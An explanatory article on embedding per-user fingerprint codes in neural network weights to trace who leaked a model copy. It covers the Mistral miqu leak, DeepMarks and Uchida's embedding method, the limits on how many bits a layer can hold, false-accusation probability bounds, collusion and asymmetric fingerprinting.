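# Fingerprinting neural network weights to identify individual users

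## What a user fingerprint is and how it differs from a watermark

A user fingerprint is a code that the owner of a neural network hides in one customer's copy of the network. Each copy carries a different code, so if one leaks, the owner can read its code and look up who received it. A watermark is the same in every copy, so it identifies the model's owner but not which customer received the copy.

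A leak in January 2024 shows when an owner might want a fingerprint. On or about 28 January, VentureBeat reported, someone using the handle "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, wrote on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" (Dataconomy, 2024). Quantising a model means storing its numbers in a shorter form so that it runs on less powerful machines. Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

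Mensch's post describes the mark only with that one word in brackets. He did not say whether all early-access customers had the same mark or each had a different one, and he named neither the customer nor the employee. No source found so far shows that the mark identified the leaker. Mistral had made the model to start work with "a few selected customers", so it may well have identified the leaker some other way. In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion under Mensch's comment, one reader wondered whether quantisation had defeated the watermark, and another replied that Mistral itself had handed out the quantised version, but neither offered evidence.

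Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recall a similar earlier leak, in which Meta's LLaMA model appeared on BitTorrent within days of its release to approved researchers only. They point out that proof of ownership does little to help the owner in such cases, because it shows that someone broke the licence but not which licensee did.

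### Weights, and two ways to inspect them

A neural network computes its answers from the input and a very large set of numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, the developer runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and uses a program to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated many times. Anyone who has the weights and the layout of the network has the model and can duplicate it by copying files.

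Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* that a network usually has far more weights than its task requires, so many settings of those weights perform about equally well. The owner can pick a setting that also carries a hidden message.

How the owner reads the message depends on what she can access. In a white-box check, she examines the suspect model's weights directly, as anyone could with the miqu files. In a black-box check, she can only send inputs and look at the answers, as is usual when someone runs a copied model behind a website. For a black-box check to work, she must train the model before handing it out to give prescribed answers to certain secret inputs, called triggers. Liu, Shin and Wang expect black-box queries to be used mainly for a first review. They would base the accusation on the weights, which an owner can obtain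 through a court-ordered disclosure or by buying the leaked copy on the grey market.

### One mark for everyone, or one for each user

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) uses "watermark" for a mark that is the same in every copy of a model and "fingerprint" for one that is unique to each copy. Owners had already hidden both kinds of mark in images, video and circuit designs, and the paper applied the distinction to neural networks that an owner distributes to many users.

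Suppose an owner sells one model to ten customers and puts the watermark 1011 in every copy. She later finds a copy on a file-sharing site and reads 1011 from it. This supports her claim that the model is hers, but only weakly, because a random four-bit reading would match one time in sixteen. Real watermarks are longer, so a match is stronger evidence. However, she can't tell from the watermark which customer's copy was shared, because all ten copies have the same one.

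Now suppose that she numbers the copies in binary instead, from 0001 for customer 1 to 1010 for customer 10. Each string is a code-vector, and her table of customers and strings is the codebook. If the leaked copy carries 0111, it is the one she gave to customer 7, but that doesn't prove customer 7 leaked it. According to Mensch, a customer's employee was responsible for the Mistral leak, and a copy stolen from the customer's servers would carry the same code.

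With numbered codes, a misread bit can also lead the owner to accuse an innocent customer. If one bit of customer 7's code (0111) is misread, three of the four possible results (0110, 0101 and 0011) are other customers' codes, and only 1111 belongs to nobody. A misread bit in a watermark weakens the owner's claim to her model but harms no one else. A fingerprint therefore needs more bits than it takes to number the users, and codes that differ from one another in several bits.

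Li and colleagues distinguish zero-bit marks, which give a yes-or-no answer, from multi-bit marks, which encode a string. A zero-bit mark can serve as a watermark, but a fingerprint has to be multi-bit, and *N* bits give at most 2^*N* different codes. In *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) embed 28 bits that the owner reads through triggers, and they report a capacity of over 268 million distinct copies (2^28). That figure counts every possible string, so if an owner issued them all, any misread bit would lead the owner to identify the wrong user, a worse problem than in the ten-customer example.

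A single code can serve as both a watermark and a fingerprint. *FedOT* (2026) describes such a code for federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train one model together under a central server. The code has *n* bits, and the first *r* are the same for all clients. The server compares these first. If enough of them match, the model comes from the group, and the server then compares the remaining *n* − *r* bits, which differ from client to client, and picks the client whose bits match best.

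The order matters because a procedure that always returned the best-fitting user would accuse someone even when the suspect model had nothing to do with the owner. *EmbTracker* (2026), another federated scheme, defines traceability as requiring the procedure either to name a client or to answer that the model is not from the group. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, likewise give the owner the option of rejecting every candidate before choosing one. They treat testing a claim against one named user as a different and simpler task.

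### The other meaning of "fingerprint"

Much of the recent literature uses "fingerprint" to mean something else. In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain of "terminological confusion" and propose using "fingerprint" for a characteristic that a model already has and "watermark" for anything deliberately embedded. By that rule, the codes in the ten-customer example are all watermarks, including the ones that differ.

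Authors use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. The survey cites one group that calls trained responses to secret triggers "instructional fingerprinting" and another that calls the same kind of mechanism "backdoor watermarking". *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* has both words in its title and concerns an embedded mark of ownership, with no separate code for each user. Several papers that give each user a separate code call it a watermark rather than a fingerprint. Liu, Shin and Wang put a "unique digital watermark" into each copy, and Zhang and colleagues write of a "unique watermark". To tell what either word means in a new paper, a reader has to check whether the owner embedded the identifier and whether it differs between copies. From here on, "fingerprint" alone means an embedded code that differs from user to user, as it does for Chen and colleagues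 and for Fei and colleagues. An "intrinsic fingerprint" is a property the model has without anyone embedding it.

An intrinsic fingerprint cannot do the work of a user's code, and a recent method makes it easy to see why. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compute their fingerprint from the weights and add nothing to them. The layers of the language models they study each contain a weight matrix known as the gate projection. From each such matrix they take the 128 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along different directions, and divide them by their sum to get proportions $p_1, \dots, p_{128}$. The layer's score is

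$$f = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i \log p_i\right),$$

which is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and reaches 128 if all directions count equally. They average the scores within eight successive groups of layers, so that eight numbers stand for the whole model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their two sets of eight numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and its instruction-tuned version have a similarity of 1.0000, even though the tuned version went through a further round of training. In a small sample, the lowest similarity among nine related pairs was 0.9727, well above the highest among fourteen unrelated pairs, which was 0.2288.

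The method can't tell ten customers apart, though, if they all have identical copies. The eight numbers depend only on the weights, so a leaked file would match all ten copies perfectly. Any other statistic computed from the weights, or from the answers they produce, would also be the same for identical copies. This method wouldn't work even if the copies differed slightly. Its similarity score stays at 1.0000, to four decimals, through a round of instruction tuning, so it is insensitive to the kind of small change that might distinguish one customer's copy from another's.

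That insensitivity is useful for tracing a model's ancestry. In April 2026 the network-equipment company Cisco published a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares the architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) and weights of two models to decide whether they share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes it as a tool for companies that download models from public sites and cannot trust the accompanying documentation. People made a similar comparison by eye during the Mistral affair. The day before Mensch's post, a user on X was already certain that miqu was the model then offered as Mistral-Medium, because the two phrased their answers in Russian identically. Mensch's explanation that miqu was an older Mistral model confirmed that the two were related, but the Russian phrasing could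 not have identified the customer.

### What a user fingerprint has to achieve

Chen and colleagues listed requirements for a fingerprint and noted which also apply to watermarks. The table restates their list in plain words.

| Demand | What it means for a user fingerprint | Does a watermark share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged accuracy | The marked copy does its task as well as the unmarked model | Yes |
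| Reliable detection | The owner seldom misses a code that is there | Yes |
| Few false accusations | The owner seldom names an innocent user | Yes, though the error there is a false claim of ownership |
| Survival of changes to the model | The code outlasts pruning, fine-tuning and attempts to overwrite it | Yes |
| Secrecy | An outsider cannot detect that the copy carries a code | Yes |
| Low cost | Writing and reading the code take little computing time | Yes, though the owner writes a watermark only once |
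| Uniqueness | No two users have the same code | No |
| Room for many users | The codebook has enough codes for everyone | No |
| Collusion resilience | The owner can still identify users who combine their copies | No |

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest, so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning is further training, typically on the user's own data. Honest users do both, as Chen and colleagues note, so a code has to withstand considerable damage even when no one is trying to remove it.

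Collusion exploits the differences between copies that make a fingerprint useful. If ten users average the weights of their fingerprinted copies, the result contains a mixture of ten different codes. Averaging ten identically watermarked copies would return the same weights, including the watermark.

The requirements also conflict. Li and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off for watermarks, in which a longer message reduces either accuracy or robustness. A watermark can avoid much of this trade-off by staying short, but a fingerprint needs more bits to give each user a unique code, support many users and keep the codes a safe distance apart. The owner has to fit all those bits into the same network.

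The amount of computation also matters more for a fingerprint than for a watermark, because the owner has to mark each customer's copy separately. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain the model for each customer when there are many of them. Three methods avoid any retraining for a new customer. Zhang and colleagues train a set of interchangeable parts once and assemble each user's copy from them. Liu, Shin and Wang merge ready-made additions into the weights, and Fei and colleagues generate a small part of an image model's weights directly from the user's code.

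Liu, Shin and Wang also require the owner to keep the unmarked original secret and release only marked copies, a condition absent from the older list. A user who had the original could subtract its weights from those of his own copy and see everything the owner had changed.

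## How a user's code is written into the weights and read back

The usual way of writing a code into weights began as a watermark. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* how an owner can train a network so that a secret calculation on its weights gives bits she chose. They briefly mentioned that she could put a different mark in each copy to track who received it. Chen and colleagues built *DeepMarks* on that idea, adding a codebook of users and a stricter target for the weights.

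### Hiding a message in one layer

Uchida and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, which are commonly used to classify images. A convolutional layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across the layer's input to detect local patterns. The layer the researchers marked most often has 64 filters. Each filter has 3 × 3 weights for each of 64 input channels, which makes 576 weights per filter and 36,864 in the layer.

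The method averages the 64 filters position by position to get a vector $w$ of 576 numbers, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the filters. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the network's outputs, and this would scramble a message that depended on the filters' order.

The owner's secret is a projection matrix $X$, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each element of $w$. To read bit $j$, she computes a score from row $j$:

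$$s_j = \sum_i X_{ji} w_i.$$

Each bit is 1 if its score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Reading an unmarked network the same way also gives a string of bits, but a random one.

To write a message, she adds an embedding loss to the network's ordinary loss $E_0$:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R, \qquad E_R = -\sum_j \big[\, b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \,\big], \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_j}}.$$

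Here $b_j$ is the bit she wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the message matters relative to the network's real task (0.01 in most of these experiments). The value $y_j$ is close to 1 for a large positive score and close to 0 for a large negative one, so $E_R$ is almost zero when every score is well on the correct side of zero, and it grows as scores move to the wrong side. $X$ stays fixed during training, and the weights adjust to it.

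Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds of matrix by using each to hide 256 bits in the 576-number layer. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Where each bit goes | Errors on test images | Embedding loss | Visible effect on the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 8.04% | – | – |
| One element of $w$ | 8.21% | 0.124 | Many weights grow, with a new peak near 2 |
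| The difference between two elements | 8.37% | 0.062 | Most weights move away from zero, in both directions |
| All elements, multiplied by random numbers | 7.97% | 0.0005 | None |

The random matrix works best because it spreads each bit over all 576 numbers, so no single number has to change much. Later schemes, including DeepMarks, also use a random matrix.

An owner can embed a message in a finished network by training it further with the embedding loss. When Uchida and colleagues did this, the network's error rate was 7.70%, against 7.66% for a network that they retrained without a message. Editing the weights directly takes less computation, but it worked much worse. An edit strong enough to get all 256 bits right raised the error rate from 8.04% to 10.57%, and a gentler edit raised it to 8.52% and left about a third of the bits wrong. Further training suits an owner with many customers,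 who can train the model once and then mark each copy separately.

### Giving each user a code

In DeepMarks, user $j$ gets a code-vector $c_j$ of $v$ bits. The owner turns each bit into a sign,

$$b_{ij} = 2c_{ij} - 1,$$

so that a 1 becomes +1 and a 0 becomes −1. She also has $v$ secret vectors $u_1, \dots, u_v$, one for each position in the code. These are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so multiplying $u_i$ by itself gives 1 and multiplying it by any other $u_k$ gives 0. She adds them up with the user's signs to get his fingerprint vector:

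$$f_j = \sum_{i=1}^{v} b_{ij}\, u_i.$$

She then retrains a copy of the finished model with the loss

$$L = L_0 + \gamma \,\mathrm{MSE}(f_j - Xw).$$

$L_0$ is the ordinary loss and MSE is the mean squared difference. As in the watermark, $w$ is the layer's weights averaged over its filters (output channels), and $X$ is a secret matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the embedding. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, aiming for an embedding loss that starts at a tenth of the ordinary loss. All users share $X$ and the $u_i$, and only the signs differ between copies.

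Because the $u_i$ are orthonormal, the embedding loss has a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(f_j - Xw) = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v} \left( b_{ij} - u_i^{T} X w \right)^2.$$

Each $u_i^{T}Xw$ is a score like the ones in the watermark, and training pulls it towards +1 or −1. The owner could multiply the two secret matrices together in advance and get the same scores from the resulting single random matrix. Li and colleagues therefore treat DeepMarks as Uchida's algorithm applied to tracing users. In practice, DeepMarks differs because its scores should equal +1 or −1, while Uchida's only have to be on the correct side of zero. This lets the owner of a DeepMarks model predict the scores if users average their copies.

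### Reading the code of user 1

Chen and colleagues use a codebook for seven users to illustrate how a code is read back. They chose the codes with collusion in mind, but identifying a user who acts alone requires only that every code be different.

| User | Code-vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 1110001 |

(Both versions of the paper have 1101011 for user 4. That must be a misprint, because the design they use gives every code exactly four 1s.)

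User 1's code becomes the signs −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, so his fingerprint vector is

$$f_1 = (u_3 + u_5 + u_6 + u_7) - (u_1 + u_2 + u_4).$$

Suppose that the owner has trained his copy so well that $Xw$ equals $f_1$, and that she later finds this copy on the internet. She takes the weights of the marked layer, averages them to get $w$, and computes $Xw$. Then she multiplies the result by each $u_i$ in turn. With $u_3$, every term of the sum disappears except $u_3$ times itself, which gives +1. With $u_1$ she gets −1. The seven scores are

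$$(-1,\ -1,\ +1,\ -1,\ +1,\ +1,\ +1).$$

She reads a score above 0.85 as 1 and any other score as 0. This gives 0010111, which is in the codebook under user 1. She doesn't need the unmarked model for any of these steps, and she can check the copy against all the users with a single reading.

The threshold of 0.85 is much closer to +1 than to −1, so a score that should be −1 can rise by 1.85 before she misreads it, but one that should be +1 can fall by only 0.15. The high threshold suits averaged copies, where she wants to read a 1 only if all the colluders had a 1 at that position. For a single user, it requires training to bring the positive scores close to +1. If user 1's third score were 0.8, she would read 0000111, which is no user's code. User 1's code would still be the nearest, but Chen and colleagues count an identification as successful only if the string matches one code exactly.

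### How much room a layer has

The equation $Xw = f_j$ is a system of $v$ equations, one for each bit, in $N$ unknowns, where $N$ is the length of $w$. If $v$ is no greater than $N$, the rows of a random $X$ are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is an exact solution for every possible code. If $v$ is greater than $N$, the possible values of $Xw$ fill only an $N$-dimensional subspace of a $v$-dimensional space. A typical $f_j$ lies outside that subspace, so training can bring $Xw$ closer to $f_j$ but cannot make them equal.

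A 31-bit code, the length Chen and colleagues used in most of their tests, constrains the layer with 576 averaged weights very little. The layer has 36,864 individual weights, so the code's 31 equations leave 36,833 independent ways to change them without affecting the code. Embedding the code can also require only small changes: if the scores start near zero, moving each averaged weight by about 0.01 is enough to bring them all to +1 or −1. This doesn't guarantee that the network will still classify images well, so the owner has to retrain it and then test its accuracy.

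Uchida's watermark can hold more because each score only needs the right sign. Uchida and colleagues still advised using fewer bits than there are elements in $w$, because the embedding loss or the error rate rose beyond that point. Li and colleagues nevertheless report embedding 1,024 bits in 576 averaged weights, 2,048 in 1,152 and 4,096 in 2,304, all without errors. When they doubled the message length for either of the two smaller layers, more than a quarter of the bits were wrong. These results agree with a general rule that $N$ numbers can usually satisfy up to about $2N$ random sign conditions. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) gives the limited capacity of weights as one reason to put a watermark in a network's activations instead, which are the intermediate values it computes from each input.

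### The layer named in the preprint is too small

In the 2018 preprint of DeepMarks, Chen and colleagues report embedding their 31-bit codes in the first convolutional layer of two networks. One was a small convolutional network for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and the other was a wide residual network (the type Uchida and colleagues had used) for CIFAR-10. The first layer of an image classifier has very few input channels, one for grey images and three for colour, so averaging over the filters leaves very few values.

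| Layer | Averaged weights ($N$) | Can 31 equations hold exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, first convolutional layer | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | No |
| CIFAR-10 network, first convolutional layer | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | No |
| MNIST network, second convolutional layer | 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 network, smallest layer that Uchida and colleagues marked | 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 | Yes |

If training found the closest possible fit with nine weights, the scores that should be +1 would average only about 0.29, so most would fall below the 0.85 threshold and be read as 0s. With 27 weights, the scores would average about 0.87, but they would vary enough that roughly half would still fall below the threshold.

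The fit doesn't have to be exact, because the owner only needs each score to fall on the correct side of 0.85. Some setting of 27 weights achieves this for almost any code, but nine weights are seldom enough. Every code in the 31-user codebook has 25 ones, and fewer than 8 in 100 choices of the secret matrix allow nine weights to raise 25 scores above the threshold together. Yet Chen and colleagues report decoding the code-vectors with 100% accuracy on both networks.

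Some part of the preprint's description must therefore be wrong, at least for MNIST. The experiments may have marked a later layer, or averaged over the input channels instead of the filters. Averaging over the input channels would leave 288 numbers in the first MNIST layer and 144 in the first CIFAR-10 layer, enough for 31 bits in either. The preprint does mix up these dimensions. It defines $D$ as the input depth and $F$ as the filter size, while the 2019 paper changes $D$ to the filter size and $F$ to the number of input channels.

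The 2019 paper refers only to a "selected" layer instead of the first one. When comparing their method with Uchida's watermark on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues say they used the same layer as Uchida and colleagues, who marked no layer with fewer than 576 averaged weights. That is more than enough for 31 bits, and for the 2019 paper's longest codes, which have 133. Chen and colleagues don't identify the layer they used for MNIST.

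### Accuracy, cost and secrecy

Chen and colleagues compared the finished model with two retrained versions, one with a fingerprint and one without. The table shows the share of test images each model classified correctly.

| Network | Finished model | Retrained without a fingerprint | Retrained with a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.66% | 99.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.85% | 91.99% | 92.03% |

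The fingerprinted copies did slightly better than the finished models, by 0.20 and 0.18 percentage points. The middle column shows that most of this gain came from the extra training. The fingerprint accounts for at most 0.06 and 0.04 points, or six and four images in test sets of 10,000. These differences are too small to support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the embedding loss reduces overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely. The table also gives only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between users or runs. The results do support the more modest claim that the code did no noticeable harm.

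It is less clear which runs the figures describe. The preprint and the 2019 paper give the same figures, although retraining in the main experiments lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training data) in the preprint and five in the 2019 paper. If the figures come from the same runs, the doubt about the marked layer applies to them too.

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues found that they could trace colluders equally well whether the MNIST copies were retrained for five epochs or 20. In the 2019 paper, they report that embedding a code takes 5.2% of the original training time for MNIST and 2.6% for CIFAR-10. The owner must repeat this for every user, so marking all 31 copies would take about 1.6 times as long as the original training for MNIST and 0.8 times as long for CIFAR-10. Reading a code takes very little computation, only two matrix multiplications.

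To check secrecy, Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of the selected layer's weights in the CIFAR-10 network with and without a fingerprint. The two look alike, which rules out the crude traces that Uchida and colleagues saw when they put each bit in one or two weights, such as the peak near 2. However, a histogram shows only how many weights have each value, not where they are in the layer, and a code that moves hundreds of weights slightly in a secret pattern would hardly affect it. Uchida and colleagues had made the same check on their random matrix, and left for future work the question of whether a purpose-built statistical test could detect the message. The histograms also don't show what a user could learn by comparing his copy with a second one.

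### Beyond two small networks

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results show that an owner can give small image classifiers separate codes and read them back without a visible loss of accuracy. Both networks sort small images into ten classes, so the results don't show whether a harder task would leave less room for the code, or how the overhead would grow with a much larger model.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, independently tested how DeepMarks affects accuracy. They wrote their own version and compared it with ten watermarking schemes on a larger CIFAR-10 network and on ResNet-50, a network for ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most schemes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and DeepMarks lowered it the least on both datasets.

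The ImageNet result is more useful than the CIFAR-10 one. Lukas and colleagues report that the marked layers had 432 weights for CIFAR-10 and 9,408 for ImageNet, which are the sizes of these networks' first layers. If they averaged over the filters, as they describe, only 27 and 147 numbers remained, and their messages appear to have been 100 bits long. An exact fit would then be possible for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. They measured the overall correlation between $Xw$ and the expected signature instead of decoding it bit by bit, so a poor fit would not show up as wrong bits. They also put only one mark in each model, so they didn't test whether an owner could tell many users apart.

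Their timings suggest that marking a model takes a smaller share of training time as models grow. On CIFAR-10, where training took an hour, schemes that write into the weights took about 9% of that time. On ImageNet, where training took 100 hours, the slowest scheme, which was not DeepMarks, took a little over 1.6%. That is still more than an hour and a half of computing for one mark, and DeepMarks needs a separate mark for each customer.

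## From extracted bits to an accusation

An owner who expects damaged copies has to accept near matches as well as exact ones, whereas Chen and colleagues require an exact match. How close a match must be depends on how many users she compares and how often she is willing to accuse the wrong user.

### Checking one user, or searching through all of them

Suppose a tip-off leads the owner to suspect that the leaked model is customer 7's copy. She compares the extracted string with customer 7's code alone and accepts the claim if the share of matching bits is above a threshold. Fei and colleagues call this claim-based verification.

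If she has no suspect, she compares the string with every code in the codebook and names the user whose code matches best, or nobody if no code passes the threshold. Fei and colleagues call this identification with rejection.

They define three rates to measure how well this works. The definitions were written for pictures made by marked image generators, but apply equally to strings read from weights.

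| Rate | Verification | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of pictures from the claimed user's copy for which the owner accepts the claim | Share of pictures from any user's copy for which at least one code passes the threshold |
| False positive rate | Share of all other pictures, from unmarked models or other users' copies, for which she accepts the claim | Share of pictures from unmarked models for which at least one code passes |
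| Correct identification rate | – | Share of pictures from users' copies that she attributes to the right user |

In identification, the false positive rate covers only unmarked models. If the owner examines a picture from customer 7's copy and names customer 3, the result counts as a true positive because some user's code passed the test, and the mistake lowers only the correct identification rate. If she accepts 990 of 1,000 pictures from marked copies and attributes 985 to the right user, the other five were either attributed to an innocent user or tied between users. A false accusation rate has to include wrong attributions as well as false positives.

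### The chance that an unrelated model matches someone

Suppose that the owner gives each of *n* users a random code of *L* bits and accepts a match with up to *e* wrong bits. She then reads a string from a model that has nothing to do with hers. There are $\binom{L}{i}$ strings that differ from it in exactly *i* places. Adding these up from *i* = 0 to *e* gives the number of codes that would count as a match. Any one user's code is equally likely to be any of the $2^L$ possible strings, so the chance that it matches is this number divided by $2^L$. The chance that at least one of *n* codes matches cannot be greater than the sum of their separate chances:

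$$P(\text{some user matches}) \le n \cdot \frac{1}{2^L}\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{L}{i}.$$

For 64-bit codes with up to five wrong bits allowed, the sum is 8,303,633. With a million users, the bound is about 4.5 in ten million. The table shows the effect of allowing more wrong bits. For the last column, we assume damage to the leaked copy gives each bit an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

| Wrong bits allowed | Chance that an unrelated model matches one of a million users (at most) | Chance of missing the real leaker |
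|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 100 trillion | 96% |
| 5 | 4.5 in ten million | 10% |
| 6 | 4.5 in a million | 4% |
| 8 | 2.8 in ten thousand | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 12 | 23 in 100 | 0.001% |

Allowing six wrong bits instead of five makes a false match ten times more likely, but it also reduces the share of leakers who go unidentified from 10% to 4%. The right choice depends partly on how many models the owner examines. If she scans 10,000 unrelated models, the expected number of false matches is at most about three when she allows eight wrong bits and at most 0.0045 when she allows five.

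Verification can tolerate more wrong bits because *n* is 1. She can allow 12 in customer 7's code and keep the chance of a false match at 2.3 in ten million. But she must choose customer 7 before she looks at the string. If she first searches the codebook for the closest user and then tests only him, she has still made a million comparisons and needs the stricter limit.

A longer code also helps, even when the proportion of wrong bits stays the same. For a million users, the bound is 1 in 100 with 10 wrong bits in 64, and about 4 in ten billion with 20 wrong bits in 128.

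Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, applied the same reasoning to an image generator, each copy of which embeds its own 48-bit code in the pictures it makes. They fixed the chance of attributing an ordinary picture to any user at one in a million. This required at least 41 matching bits with one user and 44 with 1,000 users. Among 100,000 users, they identified the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures, but for only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They never named the wrong user. The results are partly extrapolated, because the researchers made only 1,000 marked copies and represented the other users by adding codes to the codebook.

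Fei and colleagues also use random 48-bit codes, but they require 41 matching bits for any number of users up to 10,000. At 10,000 users, the bound is about 0.3%. Their measured false positive rate stayed close to zero, but they tested only 1,000 unmarked pictures, where a rate of 0.3% would produce about three errors. With a million users and the same threshold, the bound would be 31%, so their good results wouldn't carry over unless they raised the threshold. For marked pictures, *CLaW* (2026) similarly accepts the best match in the codebook only if random bits would be unlikely to match so well.

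### When the calculation fails

The calculation requires the innocent users' codes to be random and independent of the extracted string, but the string itself need not be random. A random code is as likely to be within five bits of 64 zeros as of any other 64-bit string. The bound therefore also covers innocent users when the suspect model is another user's damaged copy.

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a scheme that gives users suspicion scores instead of counting matching bits. The bound holds for any extracted string, even if reading errors aren't independent, but it requires the innocent users' codes to be independent. The paper sets the permitted chance of naming an innocent user at one in a thousand per investigation, and the scheme correctly traced all 160 unmixed copies tested.

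Fernandez and colleagues instead assume that the bits read from an ordinary picture are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits from their first extractor were "correlated and highly biased", so they added a correction based on 10,000 ordinary pictures. Without it, assigning codes at random would still have kept the average rate of false matches low, but those matches could all have fallen on the same user. In an extreme case, every unmarked model gives the same string. It is very unlikely that any user's code is close to that string, but a user whose code is close would match every unmarked model the owner checks.

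The usual way of reading weights largely avoids this bias. Each row of a secret matrix of random normal numbers is equally likely to give unmarked weights a positive or a negative score, so a threshold of zero produces fair bits. The binomial formula doesn't describe DeepMarks, because its threshold is 0.85 and its codes are designed rather than random. In the seven-user example, an unmarked network with scores near zero would give 0000000, which is safe for innocent users because it is four bits away from every code.

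Federated learning can break the independence of the codes. Each client trains its own marked copy and sends the changes to the server, which combines them for everyone. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) warns that these changes may include traces of the client's mark. A copy leaked by one client could then match another client's code more closely than expected by chance.

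A dishonest owner can also make anyone match perfectly by assigning the codes after reading the leaked model. To prevent this, the owner could deposit the codebook with an outsider before delivering any copies. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes such a procedure for intrinsic fingerprints, in which a developer registers the model and its fingerprint with a trusted third party, who records the time. Karim and colleagues use cryptographic commitments, which fix the codes in advance without disclosing them.

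### Which copy leaked, and who leaked it

If all 64 bits match customer 7's code, and the owner registered the codebook in advance, there is little doubt about which copy leaked, but it is less clear who leaked it. The owner has the original model, the secret matrix and the codebook, so she can make another copy with customer 7's code. If she or one of her employees posted it, the file would look the same as if customer 7 had. Deleting her copy after delivery wouldn't clear her, because she could make it again.

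Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, for stations that jointly train a model to detect interference with satellite navigation, cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the station that received the same copy. They assume that the server follows the rules, as most federated schemes do, but an accused client has no reason to accept that assumption. *EmbTracker* also assumes a "benign" server, and in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) the server that marks the copies also decides who leaked one.

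The code also cannot show whether a customer leaked his copy or had it stolen. The owner needs other evidence, such as access logs, to tell a careless customer from a dishonest one. If the licence makes the customer answerable for any leak of his copy, the code might be enough for a claim under the contract, but not for an accusation of deliberate copying.

One person may also hold several copies under different names. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlackCATT* that a participant in federated learning could pose as two. If he leaks one copy unchanged, the code identifies only a false name. If he combines them, he can carry out a collusion attack alone. A code that can identify up to two colluders is designed for two copies, however many people hold them, so the owner has to check her customers' identities before she distributes any copies.

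### Copies that the owner never sees

Cryptographers proposed asymmetric fingerprinting as a solution to the first of these disputes in 1996, long before anyone marked neural networks. Only the buyer knows the marked copy, whereas in an ordinary scheme the seller knows it too. Pfitzmann and Waidner explained in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997) that a seller using an ordinary scheme cannot convince a third party, because he could have made up everything he finds in the leaked copy.

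Asymmetric fingerprinting replaces simple delivery with a protocol between the two sides. In the version that Pfitzmann and Waidner describe, it works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer uses his private key to sign a text that identifies the purchase. Nobody else can produce this signature.
2. He sends the seller a commitment, which fixes the signature but hides it, and proves that the hidden signature is valid without revealing it.
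3. The two sides run a procedure that embeds the signature in the data, and only the buyer receives the result.
4. If the seller later finds the copy, she extracts the signature and shows it to an arbiter.

The signature is evidence against the buyer because the seller couldn't have made it and saw it only after the buyer's copy had leaked. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) objects to letting clients in federated learning mark their own copies, because a guilty client would not reveal his mark. That objection doesn't apply here, since the seller extracts the signature from the leaked copy.

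Some versions still require the accused buyer to take part in the trial. Pfitzmann and Waidner prefer trials without him, partly because he might have died or forgotten the password to his secrets. They also insist that the buyer's protection should not depend on trusting the office that registers buyers, because a wrongful conviction is "a fate much worse than losing some revenue". That protection lasts only as long as he keeps his copy secret, and they acknowledge that a real trial would still have to consider whether someone had stolen the copy from an honest buyer.

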